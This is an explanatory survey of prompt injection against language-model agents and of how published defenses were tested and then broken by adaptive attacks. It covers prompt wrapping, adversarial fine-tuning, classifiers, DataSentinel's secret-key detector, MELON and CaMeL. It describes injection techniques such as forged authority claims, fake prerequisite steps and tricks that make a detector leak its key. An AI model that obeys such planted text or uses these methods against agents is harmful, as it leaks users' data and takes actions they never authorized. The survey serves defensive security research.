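# Proofs, benchmarks and red-teaming: how defenses against prompt injection are judged

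## Prompt injection and what it means to call a defense secure

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker supplies text that the model should treat only as data, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as an instruction. With a simple chatbot, the damage is usually limited to a wrong or embarrassing answer. The damage can be much worse with an agent, which is a language model that can call tools. If an agent can read mail, edit files or move money, an attacker can make it do any of these things.

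Prompt injection got its name in 2022 and still has no complete fix. Researchers and companies have published many partial defenses, and people have often trusted them too much. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of those defenses had looked nearly unbreakable in the papers that introduced them. It therefore matters how people decide that a defense works.

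### An email with an instruction in it

The usual example comes from *Prompt injection explained* (2023) by Simon Willison, the programmer who popularized the term. A user asks an assistant to summarize the five latest emails. The model's input begins with a system prompt, in which the application's developer describes the assistant's job and tools, followed by the user's request. The model responds with a call to the email tool. Ordinary software then fetches the messages and adds their text to the end of the input. The model produces its next output from all of this text.

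One of the emails contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's mail to an outside address. If the model treats that sentence as the user's, it outputs a call to the send tool, and the software executes the call. The model has followed an instruction in text, as developers trained it to do, so no component has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

A model receives user instructions, web pages, emails and tool results as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the same layers of the network process all of it regardless of source (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, 2026). Developers put markers in the sequence to show where the user's turn ends and a tool result begins. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering, but not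 as a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that prompt injection works partly because models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even when the marker around it indicates a different source.

A model may ignore an instruction planted in an email, so the instruction's presence doesn't mean the attack has succeeded. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes between the presence of an instruction and a successful attack. This matters when choosing a detector, because a detector may react to instruction-like wording without showing whether the attack has taken control of the response.

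### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) calls an injection direct when it arrives in the user's turn and indirect when it arrives in content the agent takes in while working. The early demonstrations were direct. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes one by Riley Goodside, in which the prompt told the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was itself an order and the model obeyed it.

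Indirect injection is the harder problem for agents, because the attacker needs no access to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of recruiting software that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it.

Prompt injection can happen by accident. In 2024 someone built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation of one of Willison's programs and asked it about the meaning of life. In its answer, the chatbot called itself a witty gerbil. Willison explained that the search step had retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt about a gerbil, and the model had followed that prompt.

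Prompt injection and jailbreaks have different targets, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce what its developer forbids. A direct injection subverts an application that someone built on the model, and an indirect one usually works against the user. Nasr and colleagues say that jailbreaks mostly concern content that is harmful to the public, whereas injections harm particular people through leaked data, altered files or unauthorized email. Willison calls an attack prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text.

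A filter trained on jailbreaks may be useless against prompt injection. Asking an assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to someone is an ordinary request, and only the identity of the person asking makes it an attack. Jailbreaking and prompt injection do overlap. A chatbot whose safety rules sit in its system prompt is open to injection, and Willison notes that jailbreaking techniques can also defeat injection defenses, especially those that use a model as the detector.

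The definition "text that the model follows as an instruction" covers most known attacks, but not all. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email makes a factual claim, which may be false, but contains no hidden order. A defense that makes the agent disregard the email's contents will reject true approvals along with forged ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which asserted some authority in one version and was neutral in the other. Two injection detectors from Meta could hardly distinguish the versions, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test is slightly unfair, since the detectors are designed to find a different sort of text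 and weren't given what the user had authorized, but it shows how much a detector's usefulness depends on the definition behind it.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) offers a more careful definition, based on the authority that a source has over a decision. A case counts as indirect prompt injection when three conditions hold:

- The attacker controls content that the agent meets during a harmless task, and writes it using only information available in the attacker's role, or outright invention.
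- The user's request settles the decision in question, or names a record or procedure that settles it, and the attacker wants a different result.
- Accepting the planted content would cause a harm that the testers defined beforehand.

In the refund example, if the user told the assistant to check approvals in the finance system, and that system shows none, a forged approval in an email is an injection. If the user said nothing about how approvals work, the case falls outside the benchmark, though its designers allow that it may still be prompt injection in a wider sense.

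### Why databases got a fix

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is almost thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by inserting whatever a visitor typed, such as a username, directly into a command. The program puts quotation marks around the username, but a visitor can end it early by typing a quotation mark. The database then parses whatever follows as further commands, such as one that deletes a table.

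Parameterized queries solved this. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database fixes the structure of the query before it binds the name to the placeholder, so no sequence of characters in the name can become a command, and nobody has to recognize a malicious username. Narisetty and colleagues draw the lesson that "detection lost and structure won". They see the same pattern in cross-site scripting, where hostile code gets into a web page and proper output encoding contained the problem.

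In a September 2022 post, Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one parameter for the instructions and others for blocks of data. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

A SQL parser can decide whether each character belongs to the command or to a value without knowing what the value means. English has no syntax that marks this difference. The same sentence can be an order in one place and a quotation of an order in another, and a reader tells them apart by understanding the situation. David C points out that the model has no separate data and instructions inside it, and only predicts the next token. David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to misuse them. Programmers can repair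 a classical confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable".

This argument rests on how current models work, and David C states its conclusion as a likelihood. Developers can train a model to respect a boundary more often. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), for instance, describes models trained to read the contents of a marked data block without acting on them. A parser's separation holds for every input by construction, but someone has to measure how often a trained model respects the boundary.

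### Defenses inside and outside the model

An in-band defense relies on a model to recognize or ignore injected text. Examples include warnings in the prompt, special training, and a second model that screens incoming email. An out-of-band defense uses ordinary software to limit what the agent can do, no matter what an attacker persuades the model to try. Narisetty and colleagues draw an analogy with the telephone network, which once carried its control tones on the same channel as callers' voices, so people could forge them. The industry eventually moved the signaling to a separate channel.

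A crude out-of-band defense for the email assistant would block the send tool during any task that only calls for a summary. Information-flow control is more fine-grained. The software labels each piece of data by source and secrecy, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before each action. The agent could then never send a private document to an address taken from a stranger's email, however convincing the email.

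All such limits also restrict legitimate use. The usual measure of this effect is utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the defended system still completes. A defense that blocks every action stops every attack but has a utility of zero. A ban on sending mail protects a user who wants summaries but gets in the way of one who wants replies. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the defense's utility is also known.

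### What the word "secure" claims

Nobody can assess a security claim without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, controls and wants. Narisetty and colleagues use a fairly standard one for agents. Its security goals are the integrity of consequential actions, such as payments and sent messages, and the confidentiality of the data within the agent's reach. They treat the system prompt and the user's own words as trusted, and everything else as untrusted, including web pages, files, tool results and stored memory. The attacker controls at least one untrusted channel and can keep revising the attack, but cannot alter the model's weights or the enforcing software. With the email assistant, anyone who can send the user a message controls such a channel. A known weakness of this threat model is that users sometimes paste in text that a stranger wrote.

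Threat models also differ in how much of the language model the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Access | What the attacker can see |
|---|---|
| White-box | The full model: its parameters, its internal states, and gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output |
| Black-box with scores | The scores the model assigns to each possible next token, for any input the attacker sends |
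| Black-box, output only | The finished text |

An attacker's knowledge of the defense is separate from their access to the model. They may see only a commercial model's finished text and still know exactly which filter stands in front of it. Security researchers assume that the attacker knows the design, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. They do so because designs leak, and a defense that depends on secrecy is then useless. Nasr and colleagues also grant the attacker a lot of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defense rather than the tester's limited resources. Ciphers do rely on attackers running out of computing power, but breaking them takes vastly more of it than breaking a defense that a cluster of graphics processors could get through in a day.

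The most commonly reported measure of a defense is its attack success rate (ASR). *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* defines it as the fraction of adversarial prompts in which the model follows the injected instruction. Other evaluations report the fraction of scenarios in which at least one attempt achieves the attacker's goal. If exactly one of ten attempts succeeds in each of 100 scenarios, the ASR is 10% per attempt and 100% per scenario. Both figures are correct, but the per-scenario rate is more relevant to a user who faces a persistent attacker.

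Strictly, a defense is "secure" if no attack within the threat model works. A single successful attack refutes that claim, but no finite number of failed attacks proves it, because testers have tried only some of the texts that an attacker could write. Herley (2016) wrote in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse."

Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, ran into the same difficulty within days of naming the attack. However many automated tests a developer writes, some unforeseen wording may still get through, and a new version of the model puts all earlier results in doubt. Willison also argued that a defense that works 99% of the time will soon fail. Attackers search for an attempt that works, rather than trying inputs at random, and can reuse it once they find it.

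Only a proof can cover all of *A* at once, and a proof has to start from assumptions. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes a proof as a guarantee that specific properties hold within a specific model of the system if specific assumptions are true. Its example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The kernel's developers proved that it prevents leaks of confidential information, using 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that secrets could leak through tiny differences in execution time, which the proof did not cover.

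Assumptions can also be too cautious, and Herley observes that this kind of error is much harder to notice. The first successful attack exposes a threat model that underrates attackers, but no observation can prove that attackers lack an ability the model grants them. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore leads defenders to take precautions that reduce utility and that experience cannot show to be unnecessary. This is a fair complaint about computer security in general, but it applies less to prompt injection, where the embarrassing mistakes so far have come from underrating the attacker.

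A defense can be worth having without being secure in the strict sense. David C advises organizations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to keep language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. That advice only helps those with a decent estimate of that risk, which people get in several ways. They may reason from the model's training and prompt about how it will behave, or prove something about the software around it, starting from a formal definition of a leak. They may run a static benchmark, a test whose attacks were fixed before the defense existed, or an automated adaptive attacker, a program that revises its attacks in response to the defense. They may also use human red-teaming, in which people try to break the system with its owner's permission, often for prizes.

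## Arguments from how the model is expected to behave, and how they failed

Papers on in-band defenses usually combine an informal argument about how the model will behave with experiments that seem to confirm it. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024), which turns attackers' tricks into defensive prompts, reports many experiments but gives no mathematical proof that the prompts work. It finds that other defenses also lack such a proof, including those that use fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

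Many of those experimental results have not held up, and the arguments help to explain why. The papers rarely list their premises, but the premises are easy to reconstruct. Ten of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke deal with prompt injection, and they fall into four families. For each defense, the team picked the adaptive attacker that looked most likely to beat it. They mostly used each defense's original test, so their per-scenario success rates can't be used to rank the defenses.

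### Marking text and repeating the request

The cheapest defenses only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate the user's request from retrieved text, and tells the model to concentrate on the request. Prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the retrieved text, so that the model reads it last. The reasoning behind both is roughly this:

1. An injection succeeds by distracting the model from the user's request.
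2. Markers, or a second copy of the request, keep the model's attention where it belongs.
3. So the model will carry out the request and pass over the injection.

Nasr and colleagues ran both defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistants with injections planted in their data. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of cases. An attacker that searched for better wording succeeded in more than 95% of cases against both defenses.

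The 1% was probably too low even for fixed attacks. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested similar defenses on the same benchmark with four hand-written attacks. Against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, those attacks succeeded in 16.1% of cases on average without any defense, 13.4% with markers and 9.2% with a repeated request. The strongest of the four still succeeded in 43.6% of cases against markers. On Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, one very simple attack worked slightly more often with markers than without. Repeating the request takes very little extra computation, and it raised the share of users' tasks that GPT-4o completed while under attack from 69% to 78%.

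The premise about distraction failed. In one successful attack, the injected text presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Such an injection doesn't compete with the user's request, so emphasizing the request more doesn't help. If anything, a model more focused on completing the request is more likely to take the extra step. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defenses and those that worked without them.

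### Training the model to ignore injections

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign are successive defenses from overlapping teams, and Sizhe Chen of UC Berkeley is first author on all three. StruQ reserves special tokens to mark where data begins and ends, and a filter strips those tokens from incoming text so attackers can't forge them. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer doesn't follow it. SecAlign keeps the reserved tokens but trains on pairs of answers to the same injected input. Training makes the answer that follows the user's instruction more likely relative to the one that follows the injected instruction.

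The argument needs more premises this time:

1. The model can tell data from instructions, because the reserved tokens mark the boundary.
2. The examples teach it to ignore instructions inside the data, and not some other rule that happens to fit.
3. The lesson carries over to injections that look nothing like the examples.
4. So the trained model will ignore whatever an attacker plants in the data.

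SecAlign's own developers found a case where the second premise failed. The training examples had always placed the injection at the end of the data. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that models trained this way had learned to ignore the last instruction in the input, wherever it came from. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model gave no answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% after it. An injection success rate of 0% on the same benchmark was therefore very little evidence that the defense worked.

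Meta-SecAlign fixed this by moving about half of the injections to the start of the data and using the model's own answers as training targets. Utility rose to 84.5%, well above the undefended model's, and the team could only partly explain why. The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Nasr and colleagues set out to check this figure of about 2%, and their search-based attacker raised it to 96%. They also attacked StruQ, using its own test of whether an attacker can make the model output a set phrase, and succeeded in every case. Most of the successful attacks on trained models impersonated system-level messages.

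Two other teams had already found problems. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that StruQ and SecAlign's developers had measured attacks mainly with a single injected instruction. Jia and Shao's team retested the released models on two benchmarks, using many kinds of injected tasks. They scored attacks from 0 to 1 by how well the model performed the attacker's task.

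| Measure (first benchmark / second benchmark) | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written attack | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.14 |
| Gradient search | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.24 / 0.72 |
| Gradient search adapted to the defense | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 0.88 |
| Score on ordinary tasks | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.48 / 0.34 |

The rows for gradient search, a white-box attack, rest on only 50 and 25 cases, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the pattern is clear. Training stopped most hand-written attacks but was much less effective against an optimizer, and it made the models considerably worse at ordinary tasks. The original papers did not show this loss because they compared both the defended and the undefended model with an old, weak one. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the undefended Llama,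 a judge preferred StruQ's answers 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%.

They also tested Instruction Hierarchy, OpenAI's method for training models to give some sources of instructions priority over others, as deployed in GPT-4o mini. Even the hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 against it.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, investigated why gradient search had failed against SecAlign. They found that the usual search made almost the same progress with or without guidance from the gradients, so SecAlign's near-zero attack success rate came at least partly from a weak attack. Their replacement targeted the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. It succeeded in 75% of cases against a SecAlign-trained Mistral model and 57% against a Llama-3 model. With longer injected text, success rates reached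 80%. The attacker must be able to read the model's weights and know the entire prompt. Pandya and colleagues call this assumption often unrealistic, but SecAlign's developers made it in their own tests too, so the comparison is fair.

Accounts differ on how strong StruQ looked at first. Jia and colleagues give its original attack success rate under gradient search as 4%, whereas Pandya and colleagues put it at about 60%. They agree that SecAlign's was close to zero.

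The argument failed here mainly because its third premise, that the lesson carries over, did not hold. Training on fixed, simple injections taught the models to resist only similar injections. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers working on image classifiers had learned this years earlier. Adversarial training, or training a model on attacks against it, made those classifiers meaningfully robust only when the attacks were optimized anew during training.

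### The developers' second attempt

In the current version of *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues report that gradient search succeeds against their 70-billion-parameter model in 47.1% of cases, down from 98.1% without the defense. They acknowledge that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks".

In October 2026 two members of that team and Chawin Sitawarin, who had built the search-based attacker for Nasr and colleagues, published a successor, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). *SecPO* traces the earlier failure to the weak practice attacks and to a problem in the mathematics of the training objective.

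SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign both use a standard method called direct preference optimization. Let *x* be a contaminated input, *g* the good answer, which serves the user, and *b* the bad answer, which serves the attacker. Write π for the probabilities that the model in training assigns to answers, and π₀ for those of the undefended model it started from. Training minimizes

−log σ( β·log[π(*g*|*x*) / π₀(*g*|*x*)] − β·log[π(*b*|*x*) / π₀(*b*|*x*)] )

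where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the good answer gains on the bad one, but it measures both gains relative to π₀. In effect, the method rewards good answers while penalizing the model for drifting away from what the undefended model would do with the same input. That makes sense when the starting model is a good guide. Here the input contains an injection, and the undefended model tends to obey it.

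Chen and colleagues therefore imagine an ideal model π\* and put two requirements on it. For security, it should respond to a contaminated input *x* exactly as it would to the clean version *x*′. For utility, it should respond to *x*′ exactly as the undefended model does. Together these give

π\*(·|*x*) = π₀(·|*x*′)

Nobody has such a model, but the right-hand side is easy to compute during training because the developers made *x* by adding an injection to *x*′. The new loss replaces π₀(·|*x*) with π₀(·|*x*′). This puts more weight on examples where the injection would have influenced the undefended model. On a small Llama model, the old loss lowered the average log-probability of the bad answer to about −400, and the new loss lowered it to about −700.

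To deal with the weak attacks, the team searched for strong injections during training and trained the new model on them. They then let the attacker from the twelve-defense study make 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task. It succeeded at least once on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate against the new model was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. The new model showed no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks of ordinary ability.

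This is a large improvement, and the test was serious because it involved the person who built the attack. The argument still assumes that resistance to the attacks used in training will carry over to others. That is more plausible now that the training attacks are stronger, but StruQ and SecAlign also looked strong until outsiders tested them. The main tests also leave out attackers who can read the model's weights, although an appendix reports better resistance to those too. A persistent attacker would still get through on about one task in eleven, which is too many for an agent that can move money.

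### Detectors

A detector screens the text going into the agent's model or the answers coming out, without changing the model. Nasr and colleagues tested the Protect AI Detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models that their developers fine-tuned on a mix of ordinary prompts and known attacks to classify text as harmless or suspicious. Google keeps the workings of Model Armor secret.

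1. Injected text looks different from ordinary text.
2. A classifier that has seen enough of both will learn the difference.
3. The application blocks whatever the classifier flags.
4. So injections will not get through.

A single score can hide both a detector's false negatives (attacks it misses) and its false positives (harmless texts it flags). When Jia and colleagues tested the 2024 release of PromptGuard on a fixed hand-written attack, it missed no attacks but flagged 89% of the clean texts on one benchmark and 84% on the other. Its score for ranking contaminated texts above clean ones was still 0.92 on the first benchmark, where 1 is perfect. Attention Tracker, a detector that monitors the model's attention for signs of distraction, ranked texts perfectly on both benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on one of them. A perfect ranking means that some threshold would separate the two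 groups, but whoever deploys the detector has to choose the threshold in advance.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in AgentDojo. A fine-tuned classifier of the same general type as Protect AI's cut the average success of their four fixed attacks on GPT-4o from 16.1% to 2.6%, but it raised false alarms in 62% of harmless tasks. When they asked GPT-4o itself to judge whether retrieved text contained an injection, attack success fell to 1.3% with no false alarms. But this detector halts the whole task whenever it finds an injection, even one the agent would have ignored. The share of tasks completed under attack therefore fell from 69% to 21%, which helps an attacker who only wants to stop the assistant from working.

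Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor each let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%. The attacker could see each detector's verdict and confidence score. That is generous to the attacker, but anyone who downloads a detector with published weights can get the same information.

The premise that injections look different from ordinary text failed, because many of the successful ones read like routine workplace notes, with no open attempt to override the user. Out of context, such a note contains nothing for a classifier to catch, and a detector strict enough to flag it would also flag a lot of real office mail. Detectors are also neural networks, so an attacker can search for text that fools both the detector and the agent. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several detectors didn't solve the problem. They still recommend using detectors as one layer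 of protection, since detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### DataSentinel's secret key

The last family tries to detect injections using something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, rather than by judging how the text looks. DataSentinel builds on an older method called known-answer detection, in which a separate detection model is told to repeat a secret key, such as seven random letters, and to ignore the untrusted text that follows. If the key is missing from the output, the detector flags the text as having hijacked the model.

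1. Given clean text, the detection model follows the only instruction it has and outputs the key.
2. Given contaminated text, it follows the injected instruction instead.
3. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't make the model output it.
4. So the key appears only when the text is clean.

Known-answer detection cleverly uses a model's susceptibility to injection to detect injections. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), it did best among the detectors compared. It missed injections that were too weak to override the instruction to repeat a secret key but could still work on the application's own model.

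As a remedy, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) proposed in *DataSentinel* to make the detection model more likely to follow injected instructions, so that it would omit the key more reliably when the text was contaminated. They trained it through a game against a simulated attacker. In each round, the attacker adjusts the contaminated text so that the detection model outputs the key while the application's model performs the attacker's task. The trainer then adjusts the detection model so that it omits the key on those texts and still outputs it on clean ones.

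Written as an equation, the game is a minimax problem, in which one side minimizes what the other side maximizes. Let *D* be the detection model, *A* the application's model, *k* the key and *y* the output the attacker wants. Let *L*(output, model, text) be a loss that is small when the model is likely to produce that output from that text. The trainer looks for the *D* that achieves

min over *D* of { average of max over *x* of [ −*L*(*k*, *D*, *x*) − α·*L*(*y*, *A*, *x*) ] + β · average of *L*(*k*, *D*, *c*) }

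Here *x* ranges over contaminated texts, *c* ranges over clean ones, and the first average is taken over pairs of user tasks and attacker tasks. The constants α and β set how much weight each goal gets relative to the others.

An exact solution would be worth a lot. The inner maximum covers every text available to the attacker, so on average over those task pairs no such text could score better for the attacker than the final value of the game. But the assurance would extend only to attackers inside the game, and Liu and colleagues had to shrink the game to make it solvable:

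- They solved the attacker's side approximately, with a short gradient search.
- Their simulated attacker could choose only one short connecting string, which it had to reuse for every pair of tasks. A real attacker can rewrite the whole text.
- Every practice task came from one dataset and used one instruction, which asked for a brief summary.

The paper acknowledges that the fixed form may weaken the simulated attacker. It states no theorem and relies on experiments to show that the training carries over. The simulated attacker knew the key, which made it stronger than a real one in that respect. It therefore never needed a way to obtain the key, which a real attacker lacks.

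Across 35,700 contaminated texts from nine existing attacks, DataSentinel missed at most 7% in any setting and raised almost no false alarms. Liu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks of their own. Two were written by hand to satisfy the detector and hijack the application at once, and the third was optimized. DataSentinel caught all the texts from the hand-written attacks and missed at most 6% of those from the optimized one, except when the user's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). In that case it missed 87%, because an attacker can change the answer with misleading data alone, without the injected instruction that DataSentinel is designed to detect.

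Three months later, *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the third premise is false. The detection model's prompt contains both the key and the attacker's text, so an injected instruction can get the model to output the key even though the attacker doesn't know it.

They divide the detector's misses into two kinds. Let ε₁ be the probability that the detection model obeys the detector's instruction even though the text is contaminated. Let ε₂ be the probability that it follows the injected instruction. An ordinary injection has no connection with the key, so only ε₁ counts as a miss. When the injection is one that yields the key, following it is also a miss, and

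miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂

DataSentinel's training lowers ε₁ by raising ε₂. It makes the detection model more likely to follow injected instructions, which exposes ordinary attacks but also helps an attacker who takes the detector into account. More training of the same sort can't easily fix this, because the model would have to follow injected instructions in general while refusing an unlimited variety of them.

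In their tests, the detection model output the key 94% of the time on average. The attack used no gradients and needed no access to the model's weights. DataSentinel caught fewer than 13% of contaminated texts for six of the seven kinds of injected task, and as few as 1.5%. It still caught 53.5% for the seventh kind, summarization, which was the only kind used in its training. This fits the idea that the game protected mainly against attackers like the ones in it. Liu and colleagues had tested hand-written attacks with the same general aim, but DataSentinel caught every one, so those tests did not reveal the weakness.

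Nasr and colleagues broke DataSentinel differently, with an attacker that learned by trial and error. It bypassed the detector in every case, and the application's model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it did with no defense. One successful injection redefined the user's task until it became the attacker's. This undermines the second premise, because a redefinition needn't conflict with the instruction to repeat the key.

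All five researchers who wrote *DataSentinel* also worked on *A Critical Evaluation*, which appeared a month later and criticized other teams for weak adaptive tests. They knew the standard for such tests and made a fair attempt to meet it, so DataSentinel is a more worrying case than a defense whose developers never tried to break it.

DataSentinel is still accurate and takes little compute for a user who faces only existing attacks. Fine-tuning took about three hours on one graphics card, and each check added around 10% to processing time. The benefit of the special training is less certain, since Choudhary and colleagues found only about a 1% improvement on existing attacks over the detection model without it.

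### MELON's second run

At each step, MELON runs the agent a second time with the same retrieved text but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as a request for a summary. It then compares the tool calls from the two runs. If the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction to send it can't have come from the user.

1. When an injection takes over, the agent's next tool call depends on the retrieved text and hardly at all on the user's request.
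2. The injection therefore triggers the same call when the request is gone.
3. A legitimate call depends on the request, so it disappears in the second run.
4. So a matching call reveals an attack.

Zhu and colleagues reported that MELON cut the average success rate of their four fixed attacks from 16.1% with no defense to 0.24% on GPT-4o, and from 28.5% to 1.27% on Llama-3.3-70B. The second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls. On GPT-4o, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 80% to 68%, and MELON raised nine false alarms, all on tasks in which the user told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that those tasks are dangerous anyway, but the user still wanted them done.

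They also examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed. In nearly three quarters of them, the attacker's goal needed no tool call, only a misleading answer, such as advice to make an expensive purchase. MELON doesn't check answers, so it would have missed these attacks however it was tuned.

The paper's title calls the defense provable, on the strength of an error bound for an extended version. Suppose MELON uses *n* different neutral requests and averages the similarity scores, raising an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold θ. Let μ be the expected score when an attack is under way. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, then gives

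probability of a miss ≤ exp( −2*n*(μ − θ)² )

With *n* = 100, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.03% (the paper gives 0.018%). It assumes that the scores are independent, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same attack text every time. More importantly, it holds only if μ is above θ, and the attacker writes the text that determines μ.

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on Llama-3.3-70B. Their search-based attacker knew nothing about the defense at first and still succeeded in 76% of cases, because it found injections that triggered the harmful call only when the user's real request was present. Given a full description of MELON, it searched for text that would have different effects in the two runs, and the rate rose to 95%. These attacks violated the second premise, that an injection triggers the same call without the user's request. Such injections push μ below θ, where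 the bound no longer limits how often MELON misses.

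## Proofs about the system around the model

MELON's error bound failed because it assumed something about how a model would respond to text the attacker writes. Out-of-band defenses can avoid that kind of assumption, because their designers suppose that the model will follow the injected instructions and try to show that this does little harm when ordinary software controls what happens next. Proofs about such software still rest on assumptions, but these are mostly about the program, the labels on the data and the user's decisions, and much less about how the model responds to an injection.

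### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Five of its ten designers later helped break the twelve defenses in the study by Nasr and colleagues. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as a concrete version of the dual-LLM pattern, Willison's earlier proposal to have one model plan and another read untrusted text.

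Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a convenient example. A user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send private mail to a stranger. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and no untrusted data. It writes a short Python program that looks up the manager's address, fetches the emails, asks for a summary and sends it.
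2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs someone to read the emails, the interpreter passes them to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, in this case the text of the summary.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so the summary carries the labels of the emails.
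5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy for sending mail might require that the address came from a trusted source and that the recipient may read everything in the message. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

The injection reaches only the quarantined model. If that model follows the injected instructions, it can return a bad summary, but it can't add a step to the program or change the recipient.

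The labels matter more when part of the action the user requests depends on data the agent reads. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The program has to take the account number from the file, so an attacker who can edit the file can put in a different number. The plan is still what the user wanted, and only the label shows that the number came from an untrusted source.

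In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimated how much each mechanism contributes by sorting the 144 pairs of user task and injection in AgentDojo's banking suite into two groups. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so it usually fails once planning is separate from reading. In the other 47, the plan itself could serve the attacker, so the labels have to stop the attack. Separation can fail even in the first group. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the planning model responded with a program that had a branch for every tool. With CaMeL's policy checks switched off, this program let two attacks through.

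Narisetty and colleagues, summarizing the original results, report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Later measurements of CaMeL's utility look worse. Garby and colleagues found that it completed 37.5% of the banking suite's tasks on each of two newer models with its policy checks on, compared with 67% and 71% with them off. The suite has only 16 tasks, which they ran three times each, so the margins of error are wide. But *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on five models and found the same pattern. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but on four of the models it also caused the largest loss of utility when there was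 no attack.

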